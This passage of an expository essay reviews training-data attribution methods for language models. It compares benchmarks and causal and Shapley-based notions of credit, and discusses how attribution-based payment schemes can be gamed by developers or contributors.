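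Schoenegger and Roth suggest that agreement on the relative importance of documents may explain why methods with uncorrelated scores often do equally well in practice. But they test agreement on pairs of documents drawn at random from the whole dataset, so the test adds little information beyond Kendall's tau.

A simpler possible explanation for equal performance is that many different selections of documents work about equally well. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution on language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used several methods to choose text for further training of a model with 1 billion parameters. At the earlier of two training stages, the model's average score on seven tests was 46.7% with random text, 47.5% with text chosen by BM25 and 47.6% with text chosen by gradient similarity. Because random selection scored within one percentage point of both methods, their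 similar scores give almost no evidence about whether their rankings agree.

### Removing a grammatical property or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to find out which text a model had learned from. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed the sentences containing it from the training corpus. They then trained a second model on the remaining text and kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these items, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

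The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammatical tests paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, as in these examples:

- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars" and "There are all cars".
- **Question word order:** "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?"
- **Words that need a negative or similar context:** "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore".
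- **Reflexive pronouns:** "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself".

The researchers isolated the property by subtracting each training sentence's score for the incorrect sentence from its score for the correct one. The table gives results for the largest model. GradSim compares gradients without a curvature correction, and K-FAC is a simpler version of EK-FAC. The last three columns show the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

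| Property | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, text removed | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Words like "anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four properties. BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly, because subtracting the incorrect sentence's scores from the correct sentence's leaves little more than a search for the word "himself". It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on quantifiers and words like "anymore". The subtraction requires knowing the right answer and having a suitable wrong one. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for quantifiers and question word order, but much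 less well for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore".

Sindlinger and colleagues found facts harder to attribute. They tested relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each fact that the model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities. They also removed every sentence naming either entity if that entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences. Accuracy on the facts supported by the corpus fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the largest model, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Sentences naming both entities made up at most 35% of the best influence method's top ten results for the first model, and 26% for the second. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC here.

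The second Wikipedia model still got 398 of the 659 facts right whose sentences the researchers had removed. It lost the other 261 and gained 158 that the first model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the gains by the loss of competing answers. For example, a model trained on fewer mentions of Warsaw is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But each version was trained only once, with the data in a different order, so some of the losses and gains may be due to chance rather than the missing sentences.

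The amount of training text mattered most for reflexive pronouns. The influence methods found sentences with reflexive pronouns more precisely when the models had seen less text. Yet at 68 million tokens, removing those sentences raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%. Compared with the original model, the model trained without them corrected 312 test items and got 276 others newly wrong. At this size, the methods ranked sentences with reflexive pronouns highly even though removing them did not clearly lower accuracy.

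Many of the top sentences without the full property contained part of it. For "The boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high scores to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Other sentences stated the same relation about a different entity, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" without either entity.

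The researchers regard most of the related grammatical sentences as indirect evidence for the property. These sentences were not enough on their own, because the second model still failed on the test items with them in its training data. They could still help a model that has also seen the full construction. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) on 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon being tested lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. This result is better evidence of indirect influence than the resemblance between the sentences.

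Different implementations of one method can also disagree. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of making K-FAC practical, using 16 test items per grammatical property. One version compresses only the query gradients, while the other two compress both the query and training gradients. The first version's rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other two. But for every version, the share of top-ten sentences with the property was within 6 percentage points of the best version's share. All three versions estimate the same quantity, so a low correlation does not show that two methods measure different things, or even that one is much worse at finding relevant text.

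### Benchmarks with known sources

BM25 does well on some fact-tracing benchmarks partly because the supporting text repeats the query's words. Jiao and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in DATE-LM. They replaced entities in the supporting texts with related but incorrect ones, such as Google instead of Microsoft, and tested whether methods could trace the false facts that the models learned. The table shows the share of supporting texts among each method's top 50.

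| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS (Adam-rescaled gradients) | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | Not tested |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | Not tested |

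In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, attribution methods consistently beat BM25, except for the gradient dot product on the largest model. But hidden-state similarity, another simple baseline, tied with the best gradient method on the largest model and beat several gradient methods on Llama 3.2. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the simpler baselines.

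In a second test, DATE-LM hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used attribution scores to find them. With the largest model, hidden-state similarity had a nearly perfect AUPRC of 0.989, but this fell to 0.585 when the ordinary data also included safe refusals of harmful requests. LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372, while WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

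The attribution methods ranked many refusals alongside the unsafe replies, probably because their requests and style were similar. Training on a refusal should make an unsafe reply less likely, so a score that accurately predicted the effect on that reply would separate refusals from unsafe replies. The content of the documents therefore gives a reason to think the scores are wrong, which disagreement between methods alone would not.

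Yu and colleagues took their invented facts from their own benchmark, CATT. In one task, a language model with 4 billion parameters learned from documents about functions that do not exist. In one document, for example, f7 might return v7 for every input, where f7 and v7 are new tokens. The model then has to give the output of f7 on a new number, in response to a query that uses a phrase absent from those documents. In a second task, the model learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues, such as a rule that depends on whether a vehicle has stalled.

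The researchers varied how many documents stated each fact and measured what share of those documents each method recovered. TRAK recovered about 90% with one document per function but less than 10% with 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and every other gradient method stayed below 35%. On the queue rules, no gradient method exceeded 32%. BM25 did well on both tasks because the function names and the attributes in the rules were distinctive. Hidden-state similarity did poorly everywhere.

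The relative ranking of BM25 and hidden-state similarity therefore reverses between CATT and DATE-LM. Both benchmark designs are defensible, but neither result shows which method is better at attribution in general. CATT preserves rare words that link the query to its sources, while DATE-LM deliberately weakens such links. Using the last token's hidden state may also suit some document formats better than others.

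Yu and colleagues examined how much each token contributed to a document's score. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, so averaging over all of them can hide the relevant ones and make gradient scores miss the sources. In one setting, with 50 documents per function and misleading documents added, the gradient dot product recovered 1% of the sources. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%. Using the log-odds loss, which gives confidently predicted tokens more weight, gave 35%. Both changes together gave 100%. Averaged over all the tasks, the two changes together raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on which of the six methods was used.

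In one document about a queue rule, the ordinary loss gave the highest scores to the names of objects. The log-odds loss shifted the scores toward words naming the outcome, and the document rose from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500. The gradients therefore contained enough information to identify the source, but the standard way of combining them obscured it.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

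CATT counts a document as a correct source if it states the queried fact. This criterion is clear and easy to check, but it can conflict with the effect of removal. If 50 documents state the same fact, the exact leave-one-out score for each could be close to zero, as with the two copies in the earlier example. Lower recovery when more documents state the fact therefore does not always mean the estimate is bad.

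The misleading documents raise a similar problem. For a query about f7, Yu and colleagues added lines of the form "The output of g7(12) is v7", which describe a different function but repeat the query's wording and end in the same answer. These lines also train the model's randomly initialized representation of v7, a new token. Removing them could therefore change the probability of the correct answer, although they don't state the fact. Yu and colleagues say that only the documents stating a fact can influence a correct answer about it, which is too strong for this version of the benchmark. A method that ranks the misleading lines highly has failed to find the fact, but may have correctly identified text that affects the query's loss.

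This conflict can also explain why BM25 did better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact, but did worse when Chang and colleagues tested further training on the retrieved passages.

The retraining tests in which log-odds helped all three methods used an existing fact-tracing benchmark, FTRACE-TREX. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model with eight random seeds and measured the fall in accuracy on the queried facts. A larger fall means that the method found documents the model depended on. At the largest removal size, the results were:

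| Method | Fall with the standard score | Fall with the modified score |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, log-odds only | 8% | 40% |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top ten tokens | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 30% | 46% |

This is good evidence that the log-odds loss helps to find groups of documents that matter. Selecting the top tokens helped much less. Adding this step to the log-odds loss changed the fall in accuracy by at most six percentage points in either direction, whereas in the CATT setting described above, the same step raised recovery from 35% to 100%. The datasets differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that a large gain in finding the text that states a fact need not bring a similar gain in a removal test.

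Jiao and colleagues also retrained models after removing highly ranked examples. In the factual task, removing the examples found by attribution methods produced the largest changes in the models' factual predictions. In the safety task, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the retrained model safer. These tests support using the methods to find influential groups, even though some of the methods had trouble telling unsafe replies from refusals.

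Removing the top-ranked documents together favors methods that find every copy of a fact, while leave-one-out removal does not. But it tests only the top of the ranking, so a method could pass while giving most other documents scores of the wrong sign or size. Finding out whether a particular document made a difference requires a test that changes that document, or a group chosen in advance.

Agreement among several methods cannot replace such a test either. On the Pythia model in DATE-LM, the gradient dot product, DataInf and EK-FAC recovered almost the same share of supporting texts, from 0.465 to 0.472. All three start from the same gradients, so a flaw in those gradients could distort all their scores. Their agreement on a document is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements.

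## Which score answers which accountability question

Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim about a company. The company wants to know whether the chatbot would have made the claim without a certain article in its training data. The publisher of the article wants payment for its use. An engineer wants to stop the chatbot from making the claim again. All three might ask which documents are responsible, but they need different scores because each has a different change in mind.

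| Question | Change to make | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model have done this without the document? | Remove the document | Retraining without it |
| What share of the credit belongs to each contributor? | Add each contributor's data to many different subsets | Average gain over the subsets |
| What would change the deployed model? | Train it further, or unlearn the document | Behaviour of the changed model |
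| What would more data of this kind do? | Give such data more weight or a larger share of the mixture | A trial run from the current model |
| Which stage of development is responsible? | Skip the stage | Retraining without the stage |
| Does the document support the statement? | None | A comparison of the two texts |

### Sources that support and sources that influence

The last question in the table is about corroboration, not training. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support what a model wrote, from contributive attribution, which finds training data that led the model to write it. If a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, an almanac that it never trained on can corroborate the figure. The website notice may have led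 a model to answer "English" instead of "French", but it doesn't support that answer.

Some tasks need both kinds of attribution. For a tool that drafts legal documents, Worledge and colleagues want corroborating sources to check that a draft follows local law, and contributing sources to find the training documents it borrows from. They also suggest combining the two to test for memorisation, by requiring that a training text match the output exactly and have a large influence on it.

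Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark for support in *DataDignity*. They further trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and rewritten versions, then asked the models questions about the articles. Some of the versions, called anti-documents, keep an article's subject, name and style but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. Averaged over plain and disguised questions, the strongest text-search baseline put a valid source in its top ten for 37.3% of answers. A ranking model trained on pairs of answers and sources, with anti-documents as examples of wrong sources, reached 52.2%.

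Software can therefore learn to tell support from resemblance, at least for invented facts. This result is not evidence about influence, because the models' training text apparently included the anti-documents. An anti-document could have affected an answer, for instance by strengthening the link between a name and a topic, and a benchmark for support should still count it as a wrong source.

### Two copies of the same document

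Suppose two publishers supply identical copies of an article, and a model repeats the article's claim if it is trained on at least one copy. Removing only one copy from the training data doesn't change whether the model repeats the claim, but removing both stops it from doing so.

Leave-one-out removal is a version of the but-for test of causation, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Neither copy counts as a cause of the claim when the test is applied to one copy at a time. More accurate estimation would not change this result, because the true score of each copy is zero.

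The same failure occurs outside machine learning. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. If both occur, the fire does not depend on either one alone.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, reply with a looser test. An event can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some other facts had changed. The more facts that have to change, the lower the event's degree of responsibility:

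degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. Each copy of the article has a degree of 1/2, because the claim depends on one copy once the other is removed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a degree of 1.

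The degrees of the six voters in the close election add up to 6, so they are not shares of a total, and a scheme that divides a fixed sum of money would need a different measure.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does produce shares. Let v(S) be the value of a model trained on the data of a group S of contributors. Imagine adding the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the value rises when each one arrives. Then

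Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(contributors before i, plus i) − v(contributors before i)]

With two identical copies, the one added first contributes the claim and the other contributes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2, and the shares sum to 1.

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value agree here, but they often differ. Suppose document A explains a code name, and documents B and C both use it to report the same event. The model makes a claim about the event only if it has trained on A and at least one of the other two.

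| Document | Leave-one-out removal | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

All three columns are exact. The first suits someone asking whether deleting a single document would have prevented the claim, and the third suits someone dividing a payment.

The Shapley value also corrects C's score in the earlier example, where documents A and B state a fact and C hints at it. C scored −0.17 there, even though it always lowers the loss. Its Shapley value, measured by the fall in loss, is +0.1. A and B each get 0.4, and the irrelevant document gets 0.

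Getting these advantages takes a lot of computation. With 20 contributors there are more than a million subsets, and an exact calculation needs a trained model for each one, so researchers sample subsets or orderings instead. Many of the subsets are also too small to train a model anyone would deploy, yet they affect the result.

Credit also depends on whether the scores are computed for documents or for publishers. If one publisher supplies two of three identical copies, it gets 2/3 of the credit when Shapley values are computed for each document, but 1/2 when they are computed for each publisher. A scheme that pays by document therefore rewards publishers for submitting the same text more than once.

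**The order of events.** Chockler and Halpern also consider two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the causal model records only who threw, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is still 1/2 and Billy's is 0.

The order of training can also affect which publisher is held responsible. If a model is trained on the first publisher's copy a week before the second's, it may have already learned the claim by the time it reaches the second copy. A causal model that includes the order could then give all the responsibility to the first publisher, even though the order came from random shuffling, while a causal model that leaves it out treats the publishers alike. Halpern accepts that causation is relative to a stated model,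 and he counts this as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model describes the situation better.

There is some evidence that degrees of responsibility match ordinary judgment. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility within groups, in which Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgments better than a simple counterfactual model did. This is a reason to use the model to explain a verdict to people, but it does not settle who deserves payment.

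**Responsibility and blame.** Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only loaded rifle. The marksman who has it bears a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A company that unknowingly passes on a poisoned document could similarly bear full responsibility for a model's behaviour but little blame. No attribution score contains information about what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern's definitions also deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, although they consider both necessary for moral judgments.

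### Changing the model and choosing new data

The engineer who wants to stop the false claim needs to change the finished model, and deleting the article from the stored training set doesn't do that. The engineer needs to try further training or unlearning on a copy of the model and measure the result, including any damage to other abilities. Anyone who has only the finished model is also limited to this kind of test.

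Unlearning and removal score the duplicated article differently. The copies contain the same text, so unlearning one also unlearns the other. Both can therefore have high unlearning scores even though their leave-one-out scores are zero.

A successful repair does not prove where the behaviour came from. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a suppressed behaviour can return after training on other, independent facts, and that unlearning can leave gaps in related knowledge. The paper recommends using unlearning only to screen candidates, then testing them by retraining or continued pretraining.

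Matlin and colleagues mainly argue that the kinds of text that influenced a model most in the past are not always the kinds a developer should train it on next. Data that helped to form an ability may no longer improve the model, and data with little influence so far may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. In the duplicate case, a third copy would add nothing because the first already supplied the whole claim.

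The value of a data change can be defined as its effect on a chosen measure, given the model's current state, the current data mixture and the remaining training budget. A score for past influence sets none of these conditions to the values that matter for the next decision. In some studies, carefully filtered text was better at first, but unfiltered text overtook it once the model had trained on the filtered text too many times.

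The unit of data also matters. Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find the sources of toxic output from a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 21%. Suppressing selected words and their neighbours during training reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten, with little loss of fluency. Much of the influence came from short toxic passages, but the document scores combined it with the influence of common function words and odd words in harmless text.

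Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own. Their argument refutes the rule that past influence equals future value, since one counterexample is enough, but it leaves open how often the rule is wrong in practice. They still think attribution can help developers discover which properties make text useful. They would abandon that view if selection rules derived from attribution failed to beat less compute-intensive methods on new data when both used the same total compute.

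### Which stage of development is responsible

Developers usually build a model in stages, such as pretraining on web text, fine-tuning on a task and training on human preferences. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how the finished model would have behaved if the updates of one stage had not occurred. They define the effect of a stage S on a test example x as

effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

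Here γ is a performance measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and θ is the finished model. In the hypothetical run, the parameters do not change during any step of S, and all other steps run on their usual data. A positive effect means the stage improved performance.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect without a second run. They use the training log to find the change that each step in the stage made to the parameters, then carry that change forward through every later step. For plain gradient descent, a later step with step size η and curvature H multiplies the change by I − ηH, as in unrolled differentiation. The full version also accounts for momentum, which carries past gradients into later steps, and weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero. At the end of training, they multiply what remains of each change by the gradient of γ and add up the results.

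The adding up can cause a large error even in a very simple model. Suppose a single parameter t starts at 0 and the loss on a number x is ½(t − x)². Stage 1 takes ten gradient steps on x = 10 with learning rate 0.1, and stage 2 takes ten steps on x = 2 with the same learning rate. The parameter reaches 6.51 after stage 1 and finishes at 3.57. Without stage 1 it would finish at 1.30, so the true effect of stage 1 on the parameter is 2.27.

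Skipping any single step of stage 1 lowers the final value by 0.135. Ten of these effects add up to 1.35, which is 40% less than the effect of skipping all ten steps together. The sum is too low because when only one step is missing, the other nine partly make up for it, much as one copy of the article can substitute for the other.

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimate's error. This limit grows with the square of the stage's initial changes to the model, and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. The estimate should therefore be most reliable for short, late stages, and less so for pretraining, which is long and comes first.

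Experiments compared the estimates with actual retraining. On handwritten digits, the tests included a single inserted example, a batch of wrong labels, and three training stages with the digits upright, rotated 45 degrees and rotated 90 degrees. The average correlation was 0.946. Larger tests used three stages with different data for celebrity photographs (CelebA), online comments (CivilComments) and chest X-rays from three countries. The comparison method, DVEmb, traces individual examples and assumes plain gradient descent.

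| Data | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Stage estimate | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CelebA | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CivilComments | Stage estimate | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CivilComments | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | Stage estimate | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Chest X-rays | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The stage estimate had the higher correlation in eight of the nine comparisons. The CelebA results improve towards the end of training, as the theory suggests, but the X-ray results are worst for the last stage.

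Each correlation is computed across many test examples for one stage, so a high value means the estimate identifies which examples that stage helped most. Someone assigning responsibility to a stage needs the stages ranked correctly by importance, which a high correlation does not guarantee. An estimate that was 40% too low for every example would still have a perfect correlation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the comparison between stages more directly on CelebA, where a model that learns to recognise blonde hair can also pick up gender as a shortcut. They divided a training run into ten stages and scored each for its effect on predicting gender. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, while skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. They found the same pattern for mentions of race, gender and religion in CivilComments. This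 is good evidence that the scores can find stages worth inspecting.

The retraining runs that skipped whole stages did not match the formal definition exactly. They restarted the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule after the gap, whereas under the definition, both continue. This difference may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

Neither version replaces the skipped stage with anything. A developer who had decided against a fine-tuning stage would probably have trained longer on other data, or chosen different examples for the later stages. Skipping a stage also removes its data, learning rate and training steps together. To find out whether the data was at fault, one would have to rerun the stage with different data and the same settings.

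The method also needs a record of the whole training run, and it works best when the cause is confined to a few steps. When Zhang and colleagues spread poisoned images evenly over all batches, the scores were worse at singling out the poison. They describe the scores as a tool for auditing and diagnosis and ask for further checks before anyone acts on them.

### Payment and manipulation

Some researchers, companies and collecting societies have proposed paying authors according to attribution scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) argues that such schemes can reward a developer for paying authors less. In the scheme it studies, an independent auditor finds the highest-scoring training examples for each generated token and splits the payment equally among them. The developer pays nothing for examples that it owns or that are out of copyright, so it saves money whenever those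 examples displace authors' examples from the highest-scoring group.

Ordinary training can cause this. The better a model fits an example, the smaller that example's gradient tends to be. Fine-tuning on the authors' works should therefore shrink the gradients of those works, and unlearning the free works should enlarge theirs. Scores that depend on gradient size then shift towards the free works, even though the developer has trained the model more heavily on the authors' works. The developer does not need to see the scores or know which method the auditor uses.

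Keating and colleagues tested this on a model with 11 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time. Its training data was 20 popular books, of which five counted as free and 15 as the property of authors. For each of 1,000 positions in the generated text, the auditor paid for the 1,000 training examples ranked highest by TRAK or by LoGra, an influence function method that compresses gradients. A language model also classified each generated text by which of the 20 books it most resembled. The table averages the results over five ways of dividing the books.

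| Extra training | Accuracy on authors' text | Text matched to its source book | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 67.4% | 72% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on authors | 60.5% | 82.4% | 65% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | 58.0% | 79.2% | 47% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning and strong unlearning | 48.4% | 82.1% | 26% | 60% |

Strong unlearning cut the authors' payments by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The worst-hit author lost 88.6% under TRAK. In a separate test on a model trained only on *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, *Star Wars*'s share of the payment for one passage about Luke and the Death Star fell from 45% to 10%.

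The evidence that the model kept the value of the authors' works is mixed. Its text became easier to match to the right book, but its accuracy in predicting unseen text by the authors fell by 29% in the strongest version. Few developers would accept that in a product. The version with weak unlearning is more troubling, because it cut the TRAK payments by about a third while losing half as much accuracy. Before any manipulation, the authors' 72% share was close to the 75% of the books they owned, so a flat payment per book would have given them almost the same total.

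Part of the problem is that the scheme is meant to pay for past contribution, while small gradients mean only that the model has little left to learn from a text. The log-odds loss that Yu and colleagues recommend gives more weight to text that the model already predicts confidently, so it might weaken this kind of manipulation, but neither paper tests this. Payment based on removal and retraining would be harder to manipulate by changing gradient sizes, but it would pay neither owner of a duplicated article.

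Keating and colleagues want designers to test whether a payment scheme is incentive-compatible, meaning that participants have no reason to depart from the behaviour the designers intended. They do not conclude that every scheme must fail. Their own tests cover one very small model and two attribution methods.

Contributors can manipulate scores too. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and a server combines their updates into a shared model. The server gives each participant a Shapley-style value based on how much their updates improve the shared model.

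One of ten participants tried to raise its score by generating images of classes missing from its own data. It adjusted the images so that its update pointed in roughly the same direction as the shared model's recent progress. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, moving it from last place to second. Across three image datasets and three networks, the same strategy moved the last-placed participant to between second and seventh. The strategy also raised a leave-one-out score. A standard filter that discards unusual updates was worse than random guessing at finding the manipulator.

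These results are less alarming because Gao and colleagues usually chose the lowest-scoring participant as the manipulator, and such a participant would tend to score higher in any new run. In one setting, its share rose from zero to 4.5% even when it gave its images wrong labels. The generated images produced larger gains, which chance alone does not explain.

The shared model's accuracy also changed in some settings, falling by 4.4 percentage points in one and rising by 7.1 in another. Where accuracy rose, the generated images may have helped, and the score may have measured their contribution correctly. The objection in that case is that the scheme was supposed to reward people for supplying real data, and the score did not measure whether the data was real.

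### Scores as evidence in a dispute

An outside auditor often lacks the access that a removal test requires. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies auditors who have the training data but not the trained model. They can train a substitute model and compute scores on it. The scores were good approximations when the substitute had the same general architecture as the target model, even if they differed in size. The scores failed when the auditor guessed the architecture at random, even if the auditor could query the target and train the substitute to imitate its answers.

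Scores from completely untrained networks were also somewhat informative, which is useful for someone choosing data on a small budget. But these scores can't depend on anything the disputed model learned, and they can still do fairly well on benchmarks like the linear datamodeling score, which the researchers note does not test attribution for one specific model. A good result on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a score explains the disputed model's behavior.

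Even with full access, each side can choose the method that suits it. In the duplicate case, the developer can show that removing the publisher's copy would have changed nothing, while the publisher can show that unlearning the same copy makes the claim disappear. Both would be truthfully reporting exact results. Schoenegger and Roth measured low agreement between families of methods, which gives each side even more room to choose.

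Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, applied several attribution methods to a model that generates audio, then checked whether the top tracks for each query resembled one another in rhythm, harmony or timbre. The patterns of resemblance differed substantially between methods. Some methods returned nearly the same tracks for every query, so they would link the same musicians to almost every generated song.

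This fault is easy to detect without retraining by correlating a method's scores for different queries. Han and colleagues tested this check on a smaller model of written music for which retraining results were available. Among four methods, the one that best predicted retraining had an average correlation between queries of 0.022, and the worst had 0.129. Four methods is a small sample, but a court or auditor could reasonably ask for this check.

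Even an accurate score would leave much of a copyright case undecided. Han and colleagues note that courts and musicologists consider melody, harmony and rhythm separately, and that the law protects particular expression but not general style. A single number for a song's influence does not separate these elements or distinguish expression from style. Matlin and colleagues add that a measured contribution never gives a developer permission to train on contested data.

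Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, doubt that any one method could satisfy everyone. One author may want public credit, which requires naming the particular work, while another may be content with a general licence fee that needs no detailed attribution. Publishers, platforms, AI companies and readers have further aims, some in direct conflict. Wührl and colleagues propose that the parties negotiate the criteria for each use and then test whether a method meets them. They also warn that large companies have much more bargaining power than individual authors or readers, which could distort the negotiations.

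There is still a good case for using attribution scores, provided that users state the perturbation. The claim that a document has an influence of 0.3 is almost impossible to contest. It is easier to contest the claim that retraining without a named group of 40 documents, with the seed fixed and the other weights unchanged, raises the loss on a given answer by 0.3. The other side can repeat that experiment. It can also object that the group leaves out a duplicate, or that the developer would have replaced the missing documents with similar ones. These objections concern which counterfactual is fair, and Halpern observes that people already argue about this in court.

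The parties would need to agree on the behaviour measure, the unit of data and the perturbation before anyone computed a score. Otherwise each could try several combinations and present the most favourable one. They could then use scores that take little compute to narrow millions of documents down to a few candidates, and retrain to test the claim about those candidates. Li and colleagues followed this order with their planted backdoor. For the largest models, retraining may be too expensive for either side. The parties could run the test on a smaller model with the same architecture and data, but would then have to argue about whether the result carries over.
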